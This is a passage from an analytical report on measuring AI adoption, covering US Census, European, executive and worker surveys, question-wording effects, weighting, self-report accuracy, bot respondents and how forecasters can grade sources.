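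Answering is voluntary, and only about 20,000 firms, or one in ten, responded in each round at the end of 2025. Enthusiasm for AI should have little effect on who responds, because the form is about general business conditions. But overstretched firms may respond less often, and nobody knows whether they use AI more or less than others.

With 20,000 answers and a true rate of 18%, the margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, and somewhat more after weighting, so single rounds vary a little by chance. In early 2026 the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census data. One in 14 AI-using firms is very unlikely to have stopped using AI in that time. The two readings came from different panels, and averaging six rounds avoids this problem because it includes every panel once.

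The readings for large firms are much noisier because only about 2% of responses, or roughly 440 a round, come from firms with at least 250 staff. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of AI adoption "trending down" at large companies, where the six-round average had slipped from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. On a broader question, the rate for firms of the same size had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The dip may have been real on the old question, but it was a poor predictor of adoption over the following year.

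### The new question of November 2025

From September 2023, the bureau asked in the BTOS whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this wording to capture significant use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A furniture maker whose marketing staff wrote every advertisement with a chatbot could correctly answer no. Measured adoption therefore jumped from about 10% to 17% when the bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions".

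No round asked both questions, so the jump could include some real growth. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* shows that the bureau stopped collecting data from 6 October to 16 November, which left eight weeks between the last round with the old wording and the first with the new. But adoption had been growing by 68% a year. At that pace it would have risen only from 10% to 10.8% in eight weeks, so nearly all of the jump must come from the wording.

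Allen found that the effect of the new wording also varied by industry, with reported adoption rising by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The old question made sense for a consultancy, where writing a document with AI is part of producing the service. In a factory, most office work isn't directly part of production, so the old question missed more of the AI use there. Joining the two series with a single conversion factor will therefore give wrong figures for individual industries.

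Before the change, many readers took the low figures as proof that AI was spreading slowly. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* presented the first readings in 2023 as a sign that AI was not everywhere after all. According to the St. Louis Fed, researchers drew the same conclusion in several early papers from later readings of 5% to 7%, and tried to explain why AI use was so much higher among workers than among firms. The readings were good evidence that few firms used AI to make what they sold, but gave little indication of how many used it for other purposes.

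### The 34% that Europe's survey implied

Results from Europe's official survey had already suggested that the American question missed much of firms' AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey of businesses in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose, and if so, for which purposes. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and about 21% for production. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production.

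The St. Louis Fed applied this relationship to the US. In early 2025 about 7% of US firms used AI in production, which would imply that 34% used it for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. By October the production figure was 10%, which would imply 45%, but 17% of firms reported using AI when asked the new question.

Several things could explain the shortfall:

- The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff. This matters little, because leaving them out of the BTOS hardly changes its result.
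- A list of eight technologies reminds people of software that they might not think of as AI. The BTOS asks one general question with a few examples. When the Census Bureau has added more detailed questions, it has found higher adoption.
- Firms that had answered the old question several times may have gone on thinking that only substantial use counted, as Allen suggests.
- About 10–11% of respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. But even if all of those businesses did, the rate would be only about 28%.

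The 34% may also have been too high. The European survey lists production as one of several purposes, so a firm can tick marketing separately. An American firm that saw only the phrase "producing goods or services" may have interpreted it broadly, especially if it sold services. The 7% would then already include some firms that would have ticked other boxes in Europe, and multiplying it by five would overcount them.

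The new question still appears to miss some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau put to about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and early 2026. 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 23% said their workers used it for work tasks. Some managers apparently don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business.

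Even the 23% may be too low. Firms where workers use AI account for 41% of jobs, and 41% of workers say in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) that they use generative AI for their job. For both figures to be right, every worker at those firms would have to use AI, and no worker anywhere else could use it. Either the firms miss some of their workers' use or the workers overstate it.

### Counting firms and counting jobs

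A survey's result also depends on how it weights firms. A firm-weighted rate, like the BTOS's 18%, counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate, like the executives' 78%, counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. The difference is large because most firms are tiny but together employ only a minority of workers.

The table uses real shares of US firms and jobs but invented adoption rates. Each of the last two columns is the adoption rate multiplied by one of the shares.

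| Staff | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Adoption rate (invented) | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 70% | 0.6 | 39.3 |
| All firms | | | | 18% | 49% |

The same survey answers give an AI adoption rate of 18% when weighted by firm and 49% when weighted by employment. If every firm with 250 or more staff stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall by less than one percentage point, while the employment-weighted rate would fall below 10%. A forecaster interested in new small businesses needs the firm-weighted rate, and one interested in how many workers AI could soon affect needs the employment-weighted rate.

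Weighting can also correct for a sample that contains too many large firms, by giving them less weight so that the sample resembles the population. This use is easy to confuse with the previous one. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* describes separate weights for the two uses in a survey of finance chiefs. One set matches the sample to the real mix of firms, and the other counts firms by their employment when the researchers estimate effects on the whole economy.

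Bonney and colleagues report that weighting the real BTOS data by employment raises adoption from 18% to 32%. This is well below the 49% in the example because large firms' real adoption rate was much lower than 70%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* put it at 37% in the spring of 2026.

### The executives' 78%

The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty found employment-weighted adoption of 78% in November 2025. This is 60 points higher than the BTOS's 18%, and weighting by employment closes only 14 points of that gap. Goldschlag describes the 78% as a share of firms, but the survey's rate without employment weights is 69.4%.

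Even the 69.4% figure isn't an estimate for the average US firm, because large firms are overrepresented in the sample. Of the 1,032 executives who answered, 27.4% worked at firms with at least 250 staff, though only 0.9% of all firms are that large. Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

The two published averages allow a rough test of this. Suppose that all firms with fewer than 250 staff in the executive survey have the same adoption rate, x, and that larger firms have the rate z. Using the shares of the sample for the first average and the national shares of jobs for the second gives

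0.726x + 0.274z = 69.4

0.439x + 0.562z = 78

The implied adoption rates are about 61% for the smaller firms and 91% for the larger ones. These are approximate because the real weights are more detailed. In the BTOS, adoption among firms with fewer than 50 staff was below 20% at the time. Weighting therefore can't explain why firms of similar size give such different answers in the two surveys.

The definition of AI explains part of the gap. The Atlanta Fed's question covers seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a warehouse with robots counts even if nobody there uses a chatbot. But the 54% for large language models alone is still far above the BTOS's 32% for AI of any kind.

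The respondents differ too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Atlanta Fed's data together with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. It argues that executives know best what their firm uses, whereas a Census form may go to somebody junior. Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about this. Junior staff can answer "do not know", and too few do so to account for the gap between the surveys. But some may answer no without realising that other departments use AI.

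### Pressure to report AI use

Executives may know more, but they may also feel the pressure Allen describes to report AI use. That pressure is unlikely to account for most of the gap. If the BTOS's employment-weighted 32% were correct, executives at firms with about two-thirds of the remaining jobs would have to claim nonexistent AI use to reach 78%. Nine in ten executives also told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no impact on their firm's employment or productivity in the past three years, and executives used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. People trying to look advanced would probably have claimed more. But saying that a firm uses AI is a much smaller exaggeration than inventing a productivity gain, so these answers don't rule out some overreporting.

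A simpler explanation is the low bar for what counts as use. An executive who knows that one team has a chatbot subscription can truthfully say that the firm uses AI. Allen recommends using the 78% as an upper limit on the share of people who work where AI is available, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But it is a bad starting level for a forecast of how much work AI does.

A change in pressure would matter more for growth, but the Atlanta Fed had asked its AI questions only once by April 2026, so its survey could not yet show any trend.

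### McKinsey's 88%

The consulting firm McKinsey publishes the best-known high figure. Its 2025 survey put adoption at 88% of organisations, as AI News reports. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), McKinsey's next survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten of whom reported regular use of AI in at least one business function.

That question is close to the new BTOS question, so most of the difference must come from who answers. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses. McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of world GDP, which prevents a country with many respondents from dominating the result but doesn't correct for the size of respondents' employers.

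Firm size doesn't fully explain the difference either. Even very large firms in the sectors that use AI most (information, finance and professional services) reported adoption of only 50–60% in the BTOS around the end of 2025. McKinsey's respondents may be unusually interested in AI, since they agreed to take a survey about it. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and companies may be more likely to want that advice if they read that nearly all others already use AI.

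McKinsey's figure is of little use for measuring growth because it has almost no room left to rise. It barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while the BTOS rate rose by about 40% between November 2025 and October 2026, from 17.3% to 24.6%.

### Firms' plans as forecasts

The BTOS asks firms about the next six months, so their predictions can be checked against what they later do. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that plans came within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. An error of two points matters much more when adoption is 5% than when it is 20%.

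The study behind that summary, Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, found that firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then faster for a short period, and more recently at close to the rate they planned. The table gives some of the readings.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 3.9% | 6.5% | Still only 5.7% in September 2024 |
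| Early 2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% by the end of June |
| Late 2025 | 17–18% | Over 20% | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | About 20% | About 22% | 24.6% in early October |

The outcome in the third row comes from TechInformed, which also reports that firms in finance and professional services had expected too little growth. In the last three rows, firms' plans were closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change, so they are useful for forecasting about half a year ahead. However, the latest error suggests that firms now underestimate how fast they will adopt AI.

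The totals can match even if many individual firms predicted badly, because some that planned to use AI may have dropped the idea while an equal number took it up unexpectedly. The Census Bureau could check this, because it surveys each firm several times a year. The totals can also match when both are wrong. If firms overlook their workers' use of chatbots when they report current AI use, they will probably also overlook it when they predict future use.

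### The 2026 readings and "Super Intelligence"

Average adoption in the BTOS rose from 17.9% over the six rounds ending in late January 2026 to 23.3% over the six ending in early October. That is an annual growth rate of about 47%, compared with 68% in the last year of the old question. But on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate k was about 0.48, slightly below the 0.56 for the last year of the old question.

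Some of this growth could come from the survey itself. The bureau replaces the whole sample every year, so firms that had learned to think only of production have gradually left it. If those firms were answering the new question too strictly, their departure would raise measured adoption.

The bureau then changed the question again because a presidential order told federal agencies to use a new term for AI. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. According to Kent Applied, measured adoption was 24.6% in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. At the year's average pace of 0.3 points a round, adoption would have reached 24.9% and 25.2% in those two rounds, so any effect of the new wording on the total was small.

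The new term may have confused some people. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", up from 10–11% in late 2025, although no study has shown that the name is the reason. If the three extra points came from users and non-users in proportion to their numbers, they would lower measured adoption by about 0.8 points. But the bureau also replaced its examples with ones that mention generative tools for marketing, design and coding, which may prompt more firms to say yes. The two effects could largely cancel out in the total and still distort the results for particular industries.

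### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Weak surveys can also make AI look less successful than it is. In July 2025, Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, published *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Journalists and investors who thought AI was overrated soon repeated this as "95% of AI pilots fail", and Forrester used the figure to mark one of its predictions as correct.

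The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5% success rate is based on the 52 organisations, two or three of them succeeded. Even if those organisations had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The researchers called their figures only directionally accurate.

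The popular version also uses the wrong denominator, because the 5% is a share of all organisations, not of those that ran a pilot. The figure covers AI tools built or bought for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them successfully, so the failure rate was 20%.

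The definition of success was also demanding, because users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day could easily fall short, since few companies would notice the saving in their accounts. The summary then described "no measurable effect" as "zero return", and headlines described it as "failure".

The publisher also had an interest in the result. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report blamed the failures largely on tools that don't learn from feedback and recommended agents that do. The 95% figure was useful to people promoting such agents as well as to people who doubted AI.

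There is better support for the milder claim that most companies could not yet see AI's effect in their results in 2025. In Yotzov and colleagues' much larger survey, most executives also reported no effect on productivity, although they were describing whole firms, many of which hardly used AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some increase in operating profit. That figure probably overstates the share among ordinary businesses, for the same reasons as McKinsey's adoption rate. The MIT figure, however, does not give forecasters a usable estimate of how often AI projects fail.

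## Surveys of workers and the public

Managers often don't know which of their staff use a chatbot, so researchers also survey workers. These surveys can pick up free accounts, private subscriptions and use that the employer never approved. But the results depend on who agrees to answer, what they take "use" to mean and how well they remember what they did.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The RPS has tracked the US labour market since 2020 and has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Its designers copied many questions word for word from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment, so they could compare the two. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, supplies about 5,000 volunteers a round, who each earn roughly $1.65 to $2.75.

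The researchers then weight the answers by raking, which means adjusting the weights to match the population by sex, then by age, then by education and so on, and repeating the cycle until the sample matches on all of them at once. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey also agrees with official data on earnings, job tenure and working from home, which the researchers didn't use to choose the sample. The rate of ChatGPT use was close to that in a 2024 survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. That comparison is the best evidence that the volunteers aren't unusually keen on AI, although it is now two years old.

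According to FRED, the share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 31.0% in the last quarter of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, then to 43.4% and 45.2% in the first two quarters of 2026. Allen reports that only 12% used it every day in November 2025. Each survey round has about 3,500 employed respondents, so the margin of error on a change between two quarters is at least 2.3 percentage points. A typical quarterly rise of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of growth by itself, but the 10-point rise in the year to the second quarter of 2026 is far too large to be chance.

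### How the question changes the answer

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. The table shows Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026, from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, alongside RPS figures from FRED and The FRED Blog.

| Measure, second quarter of 2026 | Result | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who use AI in their role a few times a year or more | 52% | Gallup |
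| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | RPS |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job last week | 39.2% | RPS |
| Workers who use AI in their role a few times a week or more | 30% | Gallup |
| Workers who use AI in their role daily | 15% | Gallup |
| Work hours in which generative AI assisted | 6.3% | RPS |

The rates fall steadily as the definition of use gets stricter, even though two teams collected them from different panels. Most of the apparent disagreement between Gallup and the RPS therefore comes from how often a worker must use AI to be counted. The comparison is still rough, because Gallup asks about AI in general and includes workers over 64.

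Survey results also depend on which population is counted. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a survey of 1,163 people in June 2025, found that 21% of all adults, including pensioners, used generative AI in their professional role. The RPS figure for that quarter was 35.1%. About 60% of American adults have a job, so if only they use AI at work, Brookings' 21% of adults is equivalent to 35% of workers.

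Brookings' own breakdown leaves a larger gap, since 29% of workers at small businesses and 27% at larger ones used AI. But these workers make up 74% of the sample, so either Brookings counted some people without jobs or its respondents were unusually likely to be employed. A reasonable estimate is that 28% to 35% of workers used generative AI, which is compatible with the RPS.

Gallup confuses the share of employees with the share of organisations in *Artificial Intelligence*, its page of current results. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, which Gallup restates as 49% of organisations. The figure effectively weights each organisation by its number of employees, so the share of organisations is probably much lower. Gallup also added a "don't know" option to this question in the third quarter of 2025, and it warns against comparing later results with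 earlier ones.

### Random recruitment and volunteer panels

Gallup and Brookings use probability-based panels, whose operators invite randomly chosen people or households to join. People who like online surveys cannot sign themselves up, as they can for the volunteer panel that the RPS uses.

Even when a survey invites people at random, its respondents may not be a random sample, because most people decline. NORC, the research centre whose AmeriSpeak panel Brookings used, recruits 24.4% of the households it selects and keeps 82% of those. Between 20% and 70% of the members it invites then take part in a given survey. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 4% to 14% of the original selection. But NORC contacts people by post, by phone and in person, so those who rarely go online have a better chance of being in the sample.

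Volunteer panels can also disagree about growth. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) put several RPS questions to about 25,100 workers from Dynata, another commercial panel. In early 2025 they found an adoption rate of about 30%, close to the RPS rate. The Dynata rate then levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s and dipped late in the year, while the RPS rate passed 40%.

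Hartley and colleagues note that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" fell at about the same time. This is weak support for a real decline, because people who have installed an app no longer need to search for it. Gallup's broadest measure was also flat in the last quarter of 2025, but it rose again in early 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares the three surveys, and only the one by Hartley and colleagues shows a decrease. A change in which panel members responded could explain the decrease, although nobody has shown that this happened.

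### Epoch AI's tracker

Epoch AI began a monthly tracker in October 2026 that other pollsters could copy. It surveyed 2,015 adults from KnowledgePanel, which the research firm Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses. The questionnaire's list of AI services includes one that doesn't exist, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it.

Epoch AI first wrote that no respondent chose the fictitious service. On 1 December it corrected this in its public log of changes, saying that Ipsos had removed those people before delivering the data. The number removed would be useful to know because this check misses most people who answer at random. If 3% of respondents each ticked one of ten services at random, only a tenth of them would pick the fictitious one, and the rest would stay in the results as users of real products.

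In the March 2026 poll, Epoch AI also asked people who said they used Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity how they had accessed it. The answers help separate deliberate use from brief contact with a bundled assistant.

The tracker's published intervals allow for weighting, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. If half of 2,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the effective sample is 1,600. The 90% margin of error for a rate near 50% is then about two points, and about three points for the change between two months. Epoch AI uses Wilson intervals, which still work when almost nobody gives an answer. If none of 100 people uses a service, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.6%.

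Epoch AI also lists wording changes that make its October poll not comparable with those from March and July. The October questions refer to the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Ipsos ran the March poll from Tuesday to Thursday, when some people may have taken "past week" to mean the days since Monday, so the new wording could raise reported use even if nobody's habits had changed. The scale for days of use now stops at "5 or more", so it no longer separates people who use AI every working day from those who use it every day. Forecasters should start a new series with the October 2026 poll.

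### Use that people hide or overlook

*Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. According to the University of Chicago, about 60% said they used AI, but respondents put the rate among their peers at 90%. The two figures should roughly agree, since respondents and their peers belong to the same student body. KQED notes that students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating that of others, or both. Students have an obvious reason to hide AI use, but overestimation is also plausible, because a student who talks about ChatGPT is easier to notice than one who doesn't use it.

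A list experiment avoids this problem. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and another sees the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". People report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to cheating. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the second group have cheated. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates as direct questions revealed. Ordinary use at work is less shameful than cheating, so the correction for workers should be much smaller.

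People also overlook AI inside other products. Brookings cites a Gallup study from late 2024 in which 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that these products used AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) examined a month of browsing by 900 adults and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-written summary. In a Pew survey published around the same time, only 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot.

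Whether reading an AI-generated search summary counts as using AI depends on the forecast. Generating the summary uses computing power, but reading it probably does little for productivity. It is best for surveys to ask about chatbots and summaries separately. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports June 2026 results that separate them. About half of US adults used chatbots, while 60% read AI Overviews, Google's search summaries.

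There is less evidence that people exaggerate their AI use. Workers whose bosses praise AI have a motive to do so, but no study cited here measures how many report use that never happened.

### Self-reports against recorded use

People seem to remember how much they use AI better than what they use it for. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis, compared survey answers from 24 people with ChatGPT histories from 24 donors. Session lengths were similar, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week. But many more people reported writing paragraph-length prompts than did so in the histories, and the histories covered twice as many kinds of task as the survey answers. Voncken didn't match individuals' answers to their own histories, so the two groups may just have had different habits.

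*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their chatbot use with their actual use. Only 12 of 52 people correctly identified the role in which they used chatbots most. Participants underestimated how often they asked for answers to subjective personal questions and overestimated other uses.

*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a larger study that collected up to 90 days of Chrome browsing records from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites accounted for 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's, and the public's own estimates of their use correlated only moderately with the records. The records leave out phone apps and other browsers. The share of visits is also a poor measure of time spent, since a long conversation may involve only one page.

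Chat logs have their own weaknesses as a check on surveys. Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared the tasks for which RPS workers use AI with classifications of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. For example, the classification put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include this task. The classifiers are given the text but usually not the user's job, so they may label a lawyer's contract and a scientist's paper as the same kind of work.

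None of these studies tests the accuracy of the answers forecasters use most, yes-or-no responses from a representative sample of workers. An AI company and a pollster could test this by asking a random sample of workers for permission to compare their answers with their account records.

### AI agents as survey respondents

AI agents can now fill in surveys convincingly. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an agent he had built, which evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood calls the threat to online surveys "potentially existential" in the abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

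Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood tested only whether an agent could complete a survey after being given the link. They say that to do damage on a managed panel, it would also need a stable identity and a believable history across many surveys. They add that outsiders can't check his results because he withheld his code. One of the five authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

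Prolific also funded a test of 13 suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them were probably not human. On the 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the share was about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because their answers were poor and chatbots did better than people on most measures.

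Prolific's detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. With samples that small, its error rate for either group could still be 2% or 3%, and it might miss an agent unlike those in the test. Westwood objects that Prolific hasn't let outsiders examine the detector.

Human respondents who get help from a chatbot may be more common than bots. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of MTurk respondents admitted using a chatbot to fill in the survey, while nobody on Prolific did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform had used one for open-ended questions. People can also produce bad data without a chatbot. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes people abroad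 who infiltrate surveys for the money and whose answers look like a bot's.

Fake respondents are a particular problem for surveys of AI use if they tend to answer yes. If a share c of respondents are fake and all claim to use AI, a true rate of p appears in the results as p + c(1 − p). A true rate of 40% would appear as 40.6% with 1% fakes and almost 50% with 16%. At that same true rate, an increase in fakes from 1% to 5% within a year would add 2.4 percentage points of false growth.

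MTurk is the most exposed source, but none of the adoption surveys above uses it. Panels that recruit from random addresses are the hardest for outsiders to enter, although a genuine member could still hand the questionnaire to an agent. The RPS is in between because people join the Qualtrics pool online but the researchers filter out low-quality responses.

### Workers and employers in Europe

Forecasters can check other worker surveys against European data collected without an online panel. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024. Of these workers, 12% used generative AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

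Henseke compared these answers with what firms told Eurostat's survey. The correlation was 0.87 across 31 countries and 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country, so workers and employers largely agree on where AI use is common. In the EU, 13.8% of employees at comparable organisations reported using AI, and 13.5% of firms reported using it. The closeness of those two figures is partly coincidence, because one is a share of workers and the other a share of firms.

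Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported only about half as much as workers in the other two countries. Workers in Italy, Portugal, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina also reported less than their employers' answers would suggest. In some industries, many firms but few workers reported using AI, which Henseke attributes to systems that run in the background. In fewer industries, many workers but few firms did, probably because employees had started using chatbots on their own.

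Other European surveys also show the effect of wording. A telephone survey found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" in the past 12 months. Eurostat's 2025 household survey implies that about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI for work in the past three months.

### Hours and days of use

A yes-or-no answer captures only one of the three quantities that determine how much time AI saves:

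share of work time saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours assisted × time saved per assisted hour

For the second quarter of 2026, the RPS figures give roughly 39.2% × 16% × 0.35 = 2.2%. Suppose two countries both had 40% adoption, but users had AI's help for 2% of their hours in one and 20% in the other. If AI saved the same amount of time per hour of use, the second country would save ten times as much time, yet a forecast based only on adoption would be the same for both.

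Frequency of use can also grow when adoption doesn't. Gallup's figures in the table come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* (first two rows), The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* (third row), and Gallup and Kemp (remaining rows).

| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
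| Third, 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth, 2025 | About 45% | 26% | 12% |
| First, 2026 | About 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second, 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Third, 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Over these five quarters, the share of workers using AI at all grew by a third, while the share using it daily doubled. TechRadar's headline refers to the fourth quarter of 2025, when overall use was flat but daily use rose by a fifth.

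AI users in Gallup's survey also report larger benefits when they use AI for more things. According to Kemp, 45% of those with one or two uses said AI improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those with seven or more. This doesn't prove that wider use causes the gain, because people who find AI helpful will look for more uses. But the gap suggests that counting both groups as "users" hides a large difference.

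The RPS doesn't yet show that assisted hours track economic effects over time better than weekly use does. Since the second half of 2024, hours saved have grown by about 38%, close to the 39% growth in weekly use and below the 54% growth in assisted hours. The newest assisted hours may save less time than earlier ones, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

Hours saved are the least certain of the three. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that users choose how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, from less than one to more than four. They can't answer that AI slowed them down, as it did the developers in METR's first trial. Until someone checks these answers against measured work, assisted hours combined with an experimental estimate of time saved are a safer input for a forecast.

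## Correcting and weighting the indicators in a forecast

Forecasters can correct many of the errors in AI adoption statistics, but they need to choose the right statistic first, because no correction turns a count of users into hours of work. Then they can grade the source, estimate its bias, combine it with other sources and check the result against the supply of chips.

### Matching the indicator to the question

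| To forecast | Start from | Tempting but worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on productivity | Hours of work assisted, times the time saved per hour | Share of firms or workers using AI |
| Spending on AI | Revenue in audited accounts | Analyst firms' market totals |
| How many consumers use a product | Probability-based polls | The company's monthly users |
| How much AI speeds up research | Controlled studies of real tasks | AI's share of the code |
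| Share of US businesses using AI | BTOS | Surveys of executives |
| Share of US workers using generative AI | RPS | Surveys of firms |
| Demand for computing power | Tokens, checked against chip supply | Number of users |

Allen recommends the BTOS and the RPS for estimating the shares of businesses and workers that use AI. For economic effects, hours of use matter far more than adoption rates. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. If their use is typical of workers, a forecaster who treated 69% as the share of work done with AI would overstate the effect about 18-fold. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

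Audited revenue shows what AI companies sold, but not which industries bought it. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask firms how much they spent on AI in 2025. But by mid-2026 the bureau had published results only for 2023, so the AI figures may not appear until 2028.

Hardly any trials have measured how much AI speeds up research, though they would provide the best evidence. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the group's own work, in which none met its standard for an employee. That test measured whether a model can replace a researcher, not how much faster a researcher works with one. Until somebody runs a trial with current tools, forecasters have to use staff polls and allow for a wide margin of error.

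Goldschlag also warns against asking people about things they can't see. Workers, for example, are poorly placed to explain why their employer laid people off. Firms can describe AI's effects while it is new, but this gets harder once they have changed their staffing and procedures around it. Firms may therefore become less accurate about AI's effects even as they report more accurately whether they use it.

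### Grading a source

Five properties largely determine how wrong a figure can be without anybody noticing. The grades below are rough judgements, and a new audit or a reworded question would change them.

| Source | Stable definition | Known denominator | Outside audit | Hard to fake | Disinterested publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in audited accounts | Good | Not a share | Good | Good | Poor |
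| BTOS | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| RPS | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| METR's trials with developers | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Ramp AI Index | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| AI companies' user counts | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Analyst firms' market totals | Poor | Not a share | Poor | Poor | Poor |

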